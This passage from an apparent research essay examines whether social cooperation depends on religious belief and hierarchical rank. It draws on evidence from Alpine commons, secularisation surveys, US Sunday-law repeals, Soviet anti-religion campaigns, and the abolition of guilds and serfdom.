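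Törbel is strong evidence that people can cooperate without lords, but the villagers still relied on enforcement. Their official was a paid enforcer much like the one in the model, except that the villagers stayed in charge. Ostrom found that in commons that lasted, the people who checked on the users were either users themselves or answerable to them, and penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. Hooper and colleagues mention a similar finding by the archaeologist Timothy Earle, whose 1978 review of large irrigation systems found that households could often maintain them without central managers. A powerful leader seemed necessary only for defence, dividing up water rights and settling disputes.

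Ostrom's cases involved at most about 15,000 people each, and the users mostly knew who belonged to the group. Many of the groups also operated under a state. The cases therefore don't show that a country could govern itself the way a community manages a shared pasture.

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued that even cities have existed without rulers. One of their main examples is a group of settlements from around 4000 BC in what is now Ukraine. The largest had more than a thousand houses, arranged in rings, and excavators have found no palaces or royal tombs there. Graeber and Wengrow also point to Teotihuacan in Mexico, which stopped building pyramids and housed most of its people in comfortable stone compounds.

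Other archaeologists object to how much *The Dawn of Everything* builds on cases like the Ukrainian sites. Some doubt that people lived there all year, and a seasonal gathering needs less governing than a permanent city. In 2022 Michael E. Smith, who studies ancient cities, called the book's scholarship on them careless. Ian Morris defended the older view that larger societies have generally been more hierarchical, which a few exceptions can't disprove.

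The absence of palaces is also ambiguous evidence. *Burying power*, a 2019 study of a rich grave in southern Jordan, explains that archaeologists distinguish rulers who display personal wealth from "corporate" leaders, who share power among several groups and leave few signs of it. The Ukrainian settlements may have had councils that gave orders and punished people. That would still be a substantial point in Graeber and Wengrow's favour, because thousands of people would have lived together under such councils without raising any family visibly above the rest.

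### Keeping the enforcer and dropping the reverence

The evidence is strongest for an enforcer whom the members can control. The models, the experiments and Törbel all support this, and the violence in foraging bands suggests what happens without one. There is decent evidence that command helps with tasks such as whaling and war, but foragers make many simpler decisions by discussion. Respect for inherited or sacred rank has the least support. None of these studies measured it separately and found that cooperation rose with it.

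Reverence for rank could still help in two ways. First, people who obey a chief willingly don't need watching, which can be expensive. Watching the group of ten costs 5 coins out of a gain of 100, so reverence would save little there. If watching each person cost 9 coins instead of half a coin, the total would be 90, and above 10 coins each, a paid enforcer would cost more than the group gained. A poor kingdom with bad roads may have been close to that point. Second, inherited rank can settle who rules next without a fight. Elections do this too, but only where the losers accept the result.

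However, reverence makes a bad leader harder to remove. If followers think that deposing a chief would offend the gods, their belief has the same effect as the mountains around a Peruvian valley, and the chief can move from 14 coins towards 100. Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy* reports Powers's view that leaders seldom become despots in democracies because voters can remove them. AI systems in positions of authority would also be harder to remove if people came to regard their judgement as beyond challenge.

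So a society can probably keep command and enforcement while dropping respect for inherited or sacred rank, if it has an easy way to watch people and an accepted way to replace whoever is in charge. Foragers and Alpine villagers had both, but they lived in communities small enough for people to know each other. The aftermath of ending serfdom and guild privilege is a better test for whole countries, because those reforms removed rank from millions of strangers who still had to trade, pay taxes and obey the law.

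## What happened where religion declined gradually?

Many countries have become much less religious even though their governments left the churches open and fewer people simply went. If belief in God or the habit of worship was holding these societies together, cooperation should have weakened as belief and worship declined.

The decline is steep in some countries but small for the world as a whole. In *Religiously unaffiliated population change*, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) estimated that 1.9 billion people, or 24% of humanity, had no religious affiliation in 2020, up from 23% in 2010. About two-thirds of them lived in China, where the government promotes atheism. The unaffiliated share rose by at least five percentage points in 35 countries and fell by that much in none. By 2020 most people in Uruguay, the Netherlands and New Zealand had no religion. In the United States the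 share rose by 13 points over the decade, but Religion Unplugged's *U.S. Religious Decline Stalls, But No Revival Detected Among Young People* (2025) reports little change since about 2020. The pause may be temporary, because 83% of the oldest Americans identify with a religion, compared with 55% of the youngest adults, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

People who leave a religion may still believe in God. Deseret News (2025) reports that 92% of religiously unaffiliated Brazilians say they believe in God, compared with 10% of unaffiliated Swedes. Sweden is therefore a much better place than Brazil to study the effects of losing belief.

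### Practice goes first

*The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) compares adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries. Where religion has only begun to weaken, the young differ mainly in attending worship less often. In Senegal, 78% of older adults attend weekly and the share of younger adults is 14 points lower, yet almost everyone of any age is Muslim and considers religion very important, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). In countries further along, the young also care less about religion and are less likely to identify with one. In the most secular countries, such as Denmark, few people of any age attend or care much about religion, and the generations differ mainly in whether they still identify with one.

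Stolz and colleagues think that medicine and welfare states now solve problems people once took to God. Parents go on teaching the faith but stop making sacrifices for it, so their children find it less convincing, as Henrich's idea of credibility-enhancing displays would predict. The pattern does not hold in Russia, Serbia and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, where the young are about as religious as the old, and sometimes more so.

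In Europe, church attendance began to fall in the nineteenth century, the importance people gave to religion fell later, and affiliation began to fall only in the 1960s. A secular country may therefore have lost its religious practices generations ago and its beliefs more recently, but still have its religious institutions. About half of Swedes and seven in ten Danes still belong to their national churches.

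### The Nordic countries

By most measures, people in the Nordic countries cooperate unusually well. In recent rounds of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, more than 60% of people in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland said most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10% in Brazil. Transparency International's 2024 index of perceived corruption ranked Denmark the cleanest of 180 countries and Finland second. Denmark and Norway have roughly one homicide a year per 100,000 people, well below the American rate. Sweden's rate is also low, although gang shootings have become much more common there since the mid-2000s.

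How people act when they could cheat is better evidence of honesty than what they tell pollsters. In a study published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues had more than 17,000 "lost" wallets handed in at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff in Norway, Denmark and Sweden were among the most likely to contact the owner. But staff in Poland, one of the more religious countries in Europe, did nearly as well. Staff in China, where most people have no religious affiliation, were the least likely to make contact, though a later study found that many of them kept the wallet safe without sending an email. The Nordic results therefore show that people in a secular country can be very honest, but they don't show that secularity is the cause.

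The record on giving is more mixed. Up to 2024, the Charities Aid Foundation repeatedly ranked Indonesia, where nearly everyone has a religion, as the world's most generous country on an index that combines donating money, volunteering and helping strangers. In 2024, Norway, Sweden and Denmark were three of the only four countries that met the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. This aid helps many strangers, but it is funded by compulsory taxes rather than voluntary gifts.

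### A ladder, a coincidence or an inheritance

In Cognition and Culture's *A précis of 'Big Gods'*, Norenzayan argues that northern Europeans replaced gods with governments, and writes that they "have climbed religion's ladder, and then kicked it away". In his account, belief in watchful gods helped strangers cooperate when nothing else could. Since the industrial revolution, courts, police and enforceable contracts have taken over that role, and welfare states have protected people from the misfortunes that once drove them to religion.

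He says most people in these societies are atheists, which overstates it. In a 2010 European Union survey, 18% of Swedes said there was a God, 45% believed in some sort of spirit or life force, and 34% believed in neither. But believing in a vague life force is different from believing in a god who punishes theft, so most Swedes do seem to have given up the belief that matters to his theory.

The ladder image is slightly misleading, because a climber who has reached the roof no longer needs the ladder. If governments now do what gods did, religion was replaceable, but a secular country whose courts collapsed could be left with neither. Norenzayan also writes that people in most of the developing world have little faith in their police, courts or governments, and that the cooperation Big Gods make possible is "the only game in town" there. So by his own account, Denmark's success is no reason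 to expect that a country with corrupt courts could lose its religion safely.

A simpler explanation is that wealth and good government made the Nordic countries both trusting and secular, and that religion contributed little. Countries with higher incomes, more schooling and longer lives tend to be more secular, though Stolz and colleagues say nobody has yet separated the causes. Good government and religious decline also occur together in Latin America. Chile and Uruguay had the region's steepest rises in the share of people with no religious affiliation, 17 and 16 points in ten years, and Transparency International rates them as the least corrupt countries on the South American mainland.

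Supporters of the ladder explanation, like supporters of the simpler one, expect good government to weaken religion. The two groups disagree about whether religion had earlier helped to build the trust on which good government depends. Surveys of modern Danes cannot settle that disagreement because it concerns an earlier period.

A third possibility is that secular Scandinavians still rely on habits their religious ancestors formed. From the late seventeenth century, Lutheran pastors in Sweden regularly examined whole households on the catechism, and people drilled in this way may have passed honesty down through their families. There is some evidence that Nordic trust is old. The political scientist Eric Uslaner found in 2008 that Americans whose grandparents came from Nordic countries trust others more than most Americans do. Many of those families left before the modern welfare state existed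 and while the churches were still strong. The finding is consistent with an inheritance from religion, but equally consistent with one from honest officials or from a fairly equal society of small farmers.

The share of Danes who trusted other people grew from under half in 1979 to more than three-quarters in 2009. It should have shrunk if Danes were using up trust inherited from a more religious past. Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen attributed the rise partly to more education and greater confidence in state institutions. Improvements in schools and government could have hidden a loss of trust from religion's decline, but the loss would have to be smaller than the gain. In the United States, which stayed much more religious, the share fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018.

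### When the shops opened on Sundays

Comparisons between countries can't separate the effects of religion from those of everything else that changes with it. A series of American studies comes closer to doing this by using a legal change that made churchgoing less attractive.

Many US states once banned most Sunday trade under blue laws. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld such laws but left room to challenge those whose exceptions made no sense. Arkansas, for instance, let shops sell film and flashbulbs on Sunday, but not cameras. Over the following decades most states repealed their bans, at different times and for varied reasons. In *The Church vs. the Mall* (2006), Gruber and Hungerman compared states that had just repealed their laws with states that made no change that year. If weekly church attendance fell from 30% to 25% in a state that opened its shops, and from 30% to 29% elsewhere,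 they would attribute four of the five points to the repeal.

An index of how often Catholics and Protestants attend church fell by about 5%. The share who went every week fell by 15%, but the share who never went did not change, so regular churchgoers apparently went less often without giving up church. A general loss of community spirit is unlikely to explain the result, because attendance had not been falling unusually fast in these states just before repeal, and membership of other clubs and societies held steady.

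Giving to religious organizations fell by $109 a year per household, a quarter of the average. That estimate rests on only three states and is not statistically significant under the stricter of two tests. Better data from four large denominations show church spending per member falling by about 6%. Gifts to other causes did not fall and may have risen. This matters more for cooperation with strangers than the churches' losses do, since people may have moved some of their generosity elsewhere.

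Gruber and Hungerman also followed a group of young people who had reported in 1979 whether they went to church. Churchgoers were less likely to drink heavily, and repeal removed about half of that difference. Young people who had never gone to church did not change in the same way, so easier shopping alone does not explain the result well. The cocaine result is harder to believe because use among churchgoers rose by 3.6 percentage points relative to the others, more than twice the original gap of 1.4 points.

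Heavy drinking mostly harms the drinker, but voting is closer to the coin game because each voter gives up some time and a single vote almost never decides an election. Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman found in *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?* that turnout fell by about one percentage point after repeal. This is some of the most direct evidence that less churchgoing can reduce a contribution to the common good, though both the fall in turnout and the drop in attendance that caused it were small.

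### Deaths of despair

Churchgoing may also protect the people who go. In *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion*, Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom (2023) studied deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease. Among white Americans aged 45 to 64, these deaths fell until about 1990, then began to rise. By 1996, when the painkiller OxyContin went on sale, they had reached 38.5 per 100,000, compared with 33 on the earlier trend. Religious attendance had started to fall shortly before deaths began to rise. It fell most sharply among middle-aged white people without a college degree, and deaths later rose most in the same group.

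To test whether falling religious attendance caused deaths of despair, the researchers compared 24 states between 1969 and 2000, some of which repealed their Sunday laws. Among people aged 45 to 64, weekly attendance fell by about nine percentage points, though a fall that large could arise by chance about one time in nine. Deaths of despair in this age group rose by about 2 per 100,000, or 4%, with the clearest rise in suicide. Death rates from most other causes did not change.

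Giles and colleagues then applied this result to the whole country. Attendance in the hardest-hit group fell by about ten points between 1986 and 1992. If a drop of that size adds 2 deaths per 100,000, it accounts for 40% of the roughly 5 extra deaths per 100,000 before OxyContin. This figure is rough because the researchers estimated that repeal lowered attendance by between five and ten points. If repeal lowered it by only five, a ten-point drop would add 4 deaths per 100,000, or 80% of the extra deaths.

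Charles Lehman, in the Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?*, points out that opioid supply explains far more of the later surge in deaths than religious decline does. He also doubts that religion itself protected people, since a workplace or bowling league might do as much. The study partly supports him. The share of Americans who prayed daily barely changed while attendance fell, so these people seem to have kept their faith but lost their congregation. Such substitutes would have to exist, though, and Oostrom told SciTechDaily that nothing has yet given people what religion gave them.

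Researchers have also used scandals to study sudden losses of religious attendance. Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2015) compared American neighbourhoods before and after allegations that local Catholic clergy had abused children. Attendance and charitable giving fell and stayed down, but they found no clear change in religious belief or in people's attitudes towards helping others. Giles and colleagues also studied such scandals and found no consistent effect on deaths. Scandals are a poor substitute for ordinary decline because people also learn that an institution they trusted had betrayed them.

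### Societies that don't replace themselves

Secular people have fewer children. In survey data from 82 countries, people who worshipped more than once a week had 2.5 children on average, compared with 1.7 for people who never worshipped. In 2024 Sweden had about 1.4 children per woman and Finland about 1.25, below the roughly 2.1 a rich country needs to keep its population steady without immigration.

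At a fertility rate of 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, so 100 people have about 67 children and 44 grandchildren. The total population shrinks much more slowly at first, because the large older generations are still alive, and immigrants may make up the difference. A country can keep high trust and honest courts for decades while it runs short of the young workers who pay for its pensions. If cultural group selection favours groups that grow, a secular society could cooperate well and still decline relative to a religious one.

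A secular population could also survive by recruiting people raised in religious families. Suppose 100 religious women have 250 children and 100 secular women have 170. If 30% of the religious women's children give up their faith, the next generation contains 175 religious people and 245 secular ones. The secular share has risen from 50% to 58% even though secular women had fewer children. But 75 of those 245 grew up in religious homes, and there will be fewer such recruits as religious families become rarer.

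Losing religion is only part of the reason for low birth rates. Poland is much more religious than Sweden but had only about 1.1 children per woman in 2024. Most religious countries with high birth rates are also poor. Stolz and colleagues note that these countries' population growth could make the world more religious for some time, even if individual countries become less so.

### How long would the harm take to appear?

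If weekly services sustained cooperation, the harm from losing them should appear within a few years, as it did after the Sunday laws were repealed. Attendance in much of Europe has been low for long enough that any large effect on honesty or trust should be visible by now. Smaller effects, like a one-point fall in voter turnout, could easily go unnoticed among other changes.

A loss of belief could take much longer to affect behavior. Suppose that fear of God makes children honest for life, and that parents stop teaching it to children born after 1960. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 79, all of them still have the old upbringing in 1980, half have it in 2010, and none have it in 2040. If people with the old upbringing take 10% of their opportunities to cheat and others take 20%, the average rises from 10% in 1980 to 15% in 2010 and 20% in 2040. Now suppose the first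 unbelieving generation still learns honesty by copying its parents, but its own children do not. The rise then begins around 2010 and ends around 2070.

The Nordic evidence counts against the faster of these two schedules, since Danish trust rose during the decades when it should have fallen, but it provides little evidence about the slower one. Some habits may last even longer. Research cited by Kazeev and Phan suggests that the slave trades still depress trust among the descendants of their victims. If so, good habits might also outlive their causes by centuries. The secular transition itself seems to take about 250 years, an estimate that Stolz and colleagues extrapolated from 40 years of surveys.

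If habits inherited from religion take centuries to fade, the claim that cooperation depends on them is almost impossible to disprove, because its defenders can always reply that the harm is still to come. A fairer test is to compare people in one country whose families became secular at different times. If the habits are fading, Danes whose parents and grandparents were secular should cheat strangers more than Danes of the same age and income from religious families. Researchers could run the wallet and coin experiments on both groups now instead of waiting until 2070, when few people who learned the old habits at home would be left.

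## What happened where beliefs and ranks were abolished on purpose?

If a developer deliberately excluded a value from an AI system, as Kazeev and Phan propose, that would resemble the attempts by governments, and one church, to get rid of a particular belief, custom or rank. The emptying of Denmark's churches is a less close parallel because nobody planned it.

| What reformers removed | How fast | What replaced it | What followed |
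|---|---|---|---|
| Religion in the Soviet Union, from 1917 | Most churches closed within 25 years | Atheist clubs, holidays and weddings | Worship collapsed, but much belief survived |
| "Old" customs and ideas in China, 1966–76 | Months to a few years | Class struggle and loyalty to Mao | Less trust decades later where violence was worst |
| Guilds and noble privilege in western Germany, from the 1790s | A few years | A civil code and commercial courts | No measurable harm, and probably faster growth after 1850 |
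| Serfdom in Russia, 1861 | Freedom at once, land over 20 years | Fixed dues, then village communes | Better harvests, but more unrest |
| Cousin marriage in Western Europe, from about 500 | Centuries | Small households, later towns and guilds | Weaker kin ties, and perhaps more trust in strangers |

### The Soviet campaign against religion

The Soviet government attacked religious institutions, practices and beliefs at the same time. Froese (2004) reports in *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* that the number of working Russian Orthodox churches fell from 54,000 in 1914 to 4,200 in 1941. The state killed or imprisoned many of the clergy and taught atheism in schools. For a time it replaced the seven-day week with a six-day one, so that believers would often have to work on Sundays. The League of Militant Atheists, which claimed 5.7 million members in 1932, intended to eliminate religion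 by 1937. That year's census included a question about religion, and just over 56% of people said they were believers, even though saying so was dangerous. Officials abandoned the analysis, and no later Soviet census asked the question.

Worship was easier to suppress than belief. Russians' later recollections suggest that only 4% of parents attended church by 1970. The Soviet authorities also had some success with substitutes, such as a summer coming-of-age festival they introduced in Estonia to compete with church confirmation. The festival drew 36 young people in 1957, when 10,000 were confirmed in church. By 1961 it drew 7,000, and confirmations had fallen to 2,730.

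How much belief disappeared is uncertain. A survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region in the late 1960s classed only 22% as religious, but Froese doubts the figure because people had good reason to hide their faith. He blames the campaign's failure on officials who imposed atheism without allowing debate and on lecturers who knew little about religion. Propagandists told peasants to choose between the cross and the tractor, and peasants fixed crosses to their tractors. Persecution may also have strengthened belief. Freeze argues in *Subversive Atheism* (2012) that early Soviet policy made a religious upsurge possible in the 1920s.

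Froese (2004) reports in *After Atheism* that about 100 million people across the former Soviet Union joined religious groups for the first time when restrictions on religion eased. Zubovich, in *Russia's Journey from Orthodoxy to Atheism, and Back Again*, reports that about two-thirds of Russians claimed no religious affiliation in 1991, and that 71% later identified as Orthodox. But the campaign against religion had lasting effects in some places. In the 1950s the government sent young Communists to plough up grassland in the east, and Peng, in *God is not back*, found that the districts they settled were still less religious 60 years later. Peng suggests that the newcomers and the break-up of older communities made these districts less religious, which propaganda could not do.

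The Soviet Union is therefore a reasonable test of losing churches and worship, but a poor test of losing belief in God.

### Terror and unbelief arrived together

In China's Cultural Revolution, young Red Guards tried to destroy "old customs, old culture, old habits and old ideas". They wrecked temples and humiliated teachers and officials, so the campaign attacked both religion and respect for rank. People also gained by denouncing their neighbours, because it was a way to prove their own loyalty.

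Bai and Wu (2020), in *Political Movement and Trust Formation*, compared the number of deaths that official county histories attribute to the Cultural Revolution with answers to a 2012 national survey. Because psychologists think people form much of their trust in others between the ages of 8 and 22, Bai and Wu also counted how many of those years each person spent in the Cultural Revolution. Living in a fairly violent county rather than a fairly peaceful one made little difference to people who were outside that age range at the time. For people who were within it for all 11 years, it lowered the share who said that most people can be trusted by 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 54.5%. The effect was largest in families with "bad" class origins, such as former landlords.

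The official histories may leave out deaths, though the result held when the researchers checked for such errors. The larger problem for the question of values is that the study compares violent counties with peaceful ones. The attack on old customs went on in both, so the comparison would not show any harm it did everywhere.

In a place that suffered both terror and the loss of a belief, researchers can observe only their combined effect on trust. If trust fell by 6 points, terror may have caused the whole fall, or each may have caused half. Terror may even have lowered trust by 8 points while losing the belief raised it by 2. To separate the two effects, researchers need places that had one without the other, or much more of one than the other.

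The available comparisons suggest that trust fell mainly because of terror. In China, fighting between rival factions damaged trust more than political campaigns run from above. In the former Soviet Union, people who live near the sites of old labour camps trust others less than people elsewhere do. The state closed churches nearly everywhere, so the closures probably do not explain this difference.

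From the 1970s on, several states in western Germany ended compulsory religious lessons without terror and let pupils take ethics instead. Pupils who went to school after the change were less religious as adults than earlier pupils, but their ethical views did not measurably differ. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from survey answers, and the change was small because churches stayed open and parents could still teach the faith.

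After Czechoslovakia expelled its German population in the 1940s, new settlers took over the emptied towns and villages. Places with an old church developed a stronger civic life under communist rule, especially if a pastor stayed for many years. The regular contact that pastors organized may explain this better than doctrine, but a campaign that removed the pastors would have ended both.

### Guilds and feudal privilege

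Between 1792 and 1815, French armies occupied much of western Germany. They made everyone equal before the law and abolished both the lords' rights over peasants and the guilds, which had controlled entry to most trades. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compared the territories that France ruled with those it did not. It measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

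West of the Elbe, the urban share in 1800 was 12% in the occupied territories and 8% in the others. The gap was no wider by 1850, but by 1900 the shares were 44% and 36%. The researchers also counted how long each territory had kept four reforms, which were a civil code and the abolition of serfdom, feudal landholding and guilds. By their main estimate, ten more years with all four raised the urban share by about 2.9 percentage points. They think the benefits came late because open trades and equal laws mattered most once industrial technology arrived.

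Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the gains are statistically significant only in some versions of their analysis, but they found no evidence of harm. The economic historians Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley disputed the causal argument in 2016. Saxony fits that argument poorly. France never ruled the kingdom, and Saxon guilds lasted until the 1860s, yet it was among the first parts of Germany to industrialize. The study also measures the growth of towns, which is only indirect evidence about cooperation. But towns depend on strangers who trade and keep contracts, so a serious collapse of cooperation should have slowed their growth.

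These results count against Hayek's view that useful institutions have to evolve. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) wrote that the evidence did not support the view that evolved institutions are inherently better than designed ones. But the French replaced the institutions they abolished. They set up commercial courts in the Rhineland within a few years of arriving, and local businessmen later fought to keep French law. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned after Napoleon's defeat and undid most of the reforms.

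### The end of Russian serfdom

In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million serfs, peasants who could not leave their landlords' estates without permission. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compares provinces that had many serfs with provinces that had few, before and after the reform. In an average province, emancipation and the land reform that followed raised grain productivity by about 15%. *This land is my land* (2018), a summary by the American Economic Association, adds that abolition raised Russia's GDP by 17.7%. Army records suggest that people born into former serf families after emancipation grew 0.78 centimetres taller than they would have under serfdom.

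The likely reason is that landlords could no longer raise their demands at will. Suppose a serf harvests 10 sacks of grain and owes the landlord 4. If the serf works harder and harvests 12, the landlord may demand 6 the next year, and the serf still keeps 6. With dues fixed at 4, the peasant keeps 8. In provinces where landlords had already been able to commit to stable dues, emancipation brought no such gain.

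In the second stage of the reform, over the next twenty years, the state transferred land to village communes. Many communes could take plots away from families and redistribute them, which gave peasants a new reason not to improve their land and cancelled almost half of the gain from emancipation. Communes that let families keep their plots permanently did not have this effect.

Serfdom was not spread across Russia at random, so provinces with many serfs might have been about to catch up anyway. The researchers therefore used the number of serfs that monasteries had owned a century earlier, which had little to do with a province's economic prospects, and the result held. Like the German study, this one measured output rather than trust. The best evidence on trust comes from Johannes Buggle and Steven Nafziger (2021), who found no difference in trust today between areas that once had many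 serfs and areas that had few, although the areas that had many are still poorer.

### The Church and the cousins

The oldest case is unusual because a church was responsible. From about the sixth century, the Western Church forbade marriage between cousins, and by the eleventh the ban extended to sixth cousins. Marrying cousins keeps land and loyalty within a clan, so the ban gradually weakened existing cooperation within clans.

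In *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019), Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues measured how many centuries each country's population had spent under the Western Church before 1500. Each additional 500 years was associated with a roughly 90% lower rate of cousin marriage. People from countries with longer exposure were also less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The researchers found similar patterns across regions of Europe and among immigrants' children who had grown up in the same country. In Italian provinces where cousin marriage was rarer, more people gave blood to strangers.

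All of this evidence is correlational, and it links events five hundred years or more apart. The lands of the Western Church also shared Roman law, and many later grew rich, which could have built trust without any change in marriage. Rulers could often obtain exemptions from the ban, and families in north-western Europe may have been small before the Church arrived. If the account is right, though, people had centuries to replace the clan with new groups, including monasteries, self-governing towns and guilds. By the time the French reached the Rhineland, reformers wanted to abolish the guilds too.

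### "Society would fall apart"

People who now urge caution about discarding hierarchical values are making an argument with a bad record. Defenders of almost every old system of rank have said that society could not survive without it. In 1811 the historian Nikolai Karamzin warned the tsar that freeing the serfs would lead them to drink and crime and endanger the state. In 1858 James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, told the US Senate that every society needs a class to do its menial work, and that in the South slaves were that class. Gandhi opposed untouchability, but in the early 1920s he wrote that Hindu society had been able to stand because it was founded on caste, a view he later gave up.

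Some of the predictions were wrong. Planters in the British Caribbean expected bloodshed when Parliament freed about 800,000 slaves in the 1830s, but there was little violence. White Southerners predicted that freed slaves would massacre their former owners or die out, unable to look after themselves. Neither happened, and literacy among Black Americans rose from about a fifth in 1870 to more than two-thirds in 1910.

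Other predictions were partly right. Peasant protests increased in Russia after 1861, perhaps because the reform gave peasants less than they had expected. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, also cite historians who credit landlords with keeping order and feeding peasants during famines. Sugar production fell steeply in Jamaica, where freed people could move to plots of their own, but held up in Barbados, where the estates owned nearly all the land. The fall in Jamaica is weak evidence of lost cooperation, because people who had worked under threat of the whip were not cooperating in any sense worth preserving, and many left as soon as they could.

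Replacement institutions mattered a great deal to the people these reforms freed. In the American South, federal troops gave Black citizens some protection while they voted and held office. After the last troops withdrew from that role in 1877, white violence and new state laws took away most of those rights. The old rulers, not the freed slaves, committed most of the violence after abolition.

Caste is a weaker test because so much of it remains. India's 1950 constitution outlawed untouchability and the country held together, but in a 2011–12 survey more than a quarter of households admitted to still practising it.

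The failed predictions show that such warnings are weak evidence. Suppose one old practice in ten is essential, meaning that cooperation would fall without it because nothing else in place serves the same purpose. If defenders predict disaster for 95% of essential practices and 90% of the others, hearing the prediction raises the chance that a practice is essential only from 10% to 10.5%. Visible damage soon after a practice is removed, as in Bali's rice fields, is much stronger evidence. If such damage follows the removal of 80% of essential practices and 10% of the others, seeing it raises the chance from 10% to 47%.

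The objection is also stronger against rank than against religion. Slaveholders and landlords profited from the arrangements they defended, so there was good reason to distrust them. Some defenders of religion profit from it too, but a poor farmer who fears divine punishment for theft personally bears the burden of that fear. The abolitions ended some people's legal power over others but left everyone free to respect whomever they liked. They support the view that cooperation can survive without lords, as models of paid leaders also imply, but they don't show what happens when respect for rank itself disappears.

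### Speed, substitutes and who chooses

Speed alone doesn't explain why some abolitions succeeded and others failed. The French abolished guilds within a few years and Alexander II freed the serfs all at once, apparently without lasting harm to the economy. The Soviet campaign was also fast, but it failed by its own standard. The quality of what replaced the old institutions seems to matter more. The best evidence comes from Russia, where peasants freed by the same law did worse under communes that could take back their land.

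In most of these cases ordinary people didn't choose the change, so asking whether they did isn't enough either. A foreign army reformed the Rhineland, for example. But the French and Russian reforms let people do things that had been forbidden, and a weaver who admired the old guild masters could still take their advice. Soviet believers had no such choice. The ban on cousin marriage also forbade something people wanted, and the Church needed centuries to make it work. An AI system that helps users question their elders is closer to the German reforms than one that refuses to discuss God with believers is.

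These conclusions rest on only the five cases in the table. Each removal could be fast or slow, imposed or chosen, and with or without a good substitute, which makes eight possible combinations, or sixteen if we also separate cases with and without terror. The cases are not independent, since Prussia reformed partly in response to France, and Mao's party had learned from the Soviet one. Only two of the five were campaigns against religion, and both came with mass killing.

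## Can states, courts or AI systems do the same work?

Religion and rank have supported cooperation in at least five ways, and a substitute that does one of them well may not do the others. For example, the commercial courts that the French brought to the Rhineland could settle disputes between traders, but they did not hold feast days, give anyone a reason to die for the town or tell a traveller whom to trust.

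| Work | Older means | Possible substitutes | Main weakness of the substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | A god who sees everything, neighbours at worship | Auditors, cameras, software | They miss what nobody records |
| Punishing | Hell, illness sent by spirits, a chief's anger | Fines, prison, a closed account | They cost money and can hit innocent people |
| Coordinating | Temple calendars, a chief's orders | Laws, markets, planning software | Someone must know what needs coordinating |
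| Marking who belongs | Fasts, dress, shared worship | Citizenship, credit records, customer reviews | They show past conduct better than commitment |
| Motivating sacrifice | Heaven, honour, loyalty to a lord | Pay, pensions, patriotism | Pay is useless to someone who expects to die |

Coordination is probably the easiest function to replace, since a government office could have announced Bali's planting dates as well as the temples did. Sacrifice looks hardest, but a state can inspire it without religion. The officially atheist Soviet Union kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people. But it relied on conscription and terror as well as patriotism, and in 1943 Stalin let the Orthodox Church elect a patriarch again, presumably because he expected the Church to help the war effort. Patriotism is also a value, so a state that replaces religion with it still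 relies on people's values.

### Do people trade gods for governments?

If a government can partly substitute for God, people should rely on God more when the government looks weak. The psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2010. Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country* describes an experiment in which 48 Canadians read an invented news article. Those who read that their government might soon fall expressed a stronger belief that God, or something like God, controls events. In Malaysia, according to Kellogg Insight, people believed more in a controlling God before an election, when the government seemed unstable, than just after it. Conversely, people led to believe that God is unlikely to intervene in the world supported their government more. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* adds that an unstable government did not make people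 see God as a greater source of meaning, so they seem to have wanted control rather than meaning.

These studies are about the comfort of thinking that someone is in charge, which may have little to do with honesty. Their theory has also failed an important test. Kay and others reported in *God and the Government* (2008) that people who felt less control over their own lives defended God and government more. One of those experiments had only about nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated it with 829 Americans and Dutch people in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019). Making people feel less in control did not strengthen their belief in a controlling God. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe more in such a God, but the Dutch showed no such pattern. The replication didn't test how people react when a government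 becomes unstable, but an experiment that did, on 48 Canadians, deserves similar doubt.

A second line of research is closer to the coin game because it concerns punishment. *Outsourcing punishment to God* (Laurin, Shariff and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments on whether believers leave the punishment of wrongdoers to God. In the game it used, one player divides $20 with another. A third player has $10 and can spend it to punish a selfish split, with each $1 spent taking $3 from the first player. Among twenty students who imagined being the third player, those who believed more strongly in a God who controls events said they would spend less on punishment. When 55 students then played for real money, those with a stronger belief in a controlling God again punished less, but only if they had answered questions about God before playing. After the same questions, students who were more religious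 in general punished more. Another study linked belief in a controlling God to weaker support for punishment by the state.

The samples were tiny, but a much larger experiment has since supported the idea. *Outsourcing punishment to karma* reports that, among 1,603 adults in the United States and Singapore, those prompted to think about karma were less inclined to punish selfishness. The researchers fixed their methods in advance.

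So if people lose their fear of divine punishment, they may do more of the punishing themselves. Suppose a player in the coin game expects a god to take 5 coins from a free rider and the neighbours to take 4. Without the god, the neighbours would have to take more than 8 coins to deter cheating. The experiments suggest that they would take more than before, but give no reason to think they would take twice as much. The kind of god may matter too, as *Divine Forgiveness and Human Support for State-Sanctioned Punishment* raises the possibility that people who believe in a forgiving God see punishment as their own job. If so, a chatbot that taught believers about a loving God but left out hell might increase their support for prisons.

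### Gods who punish without watching

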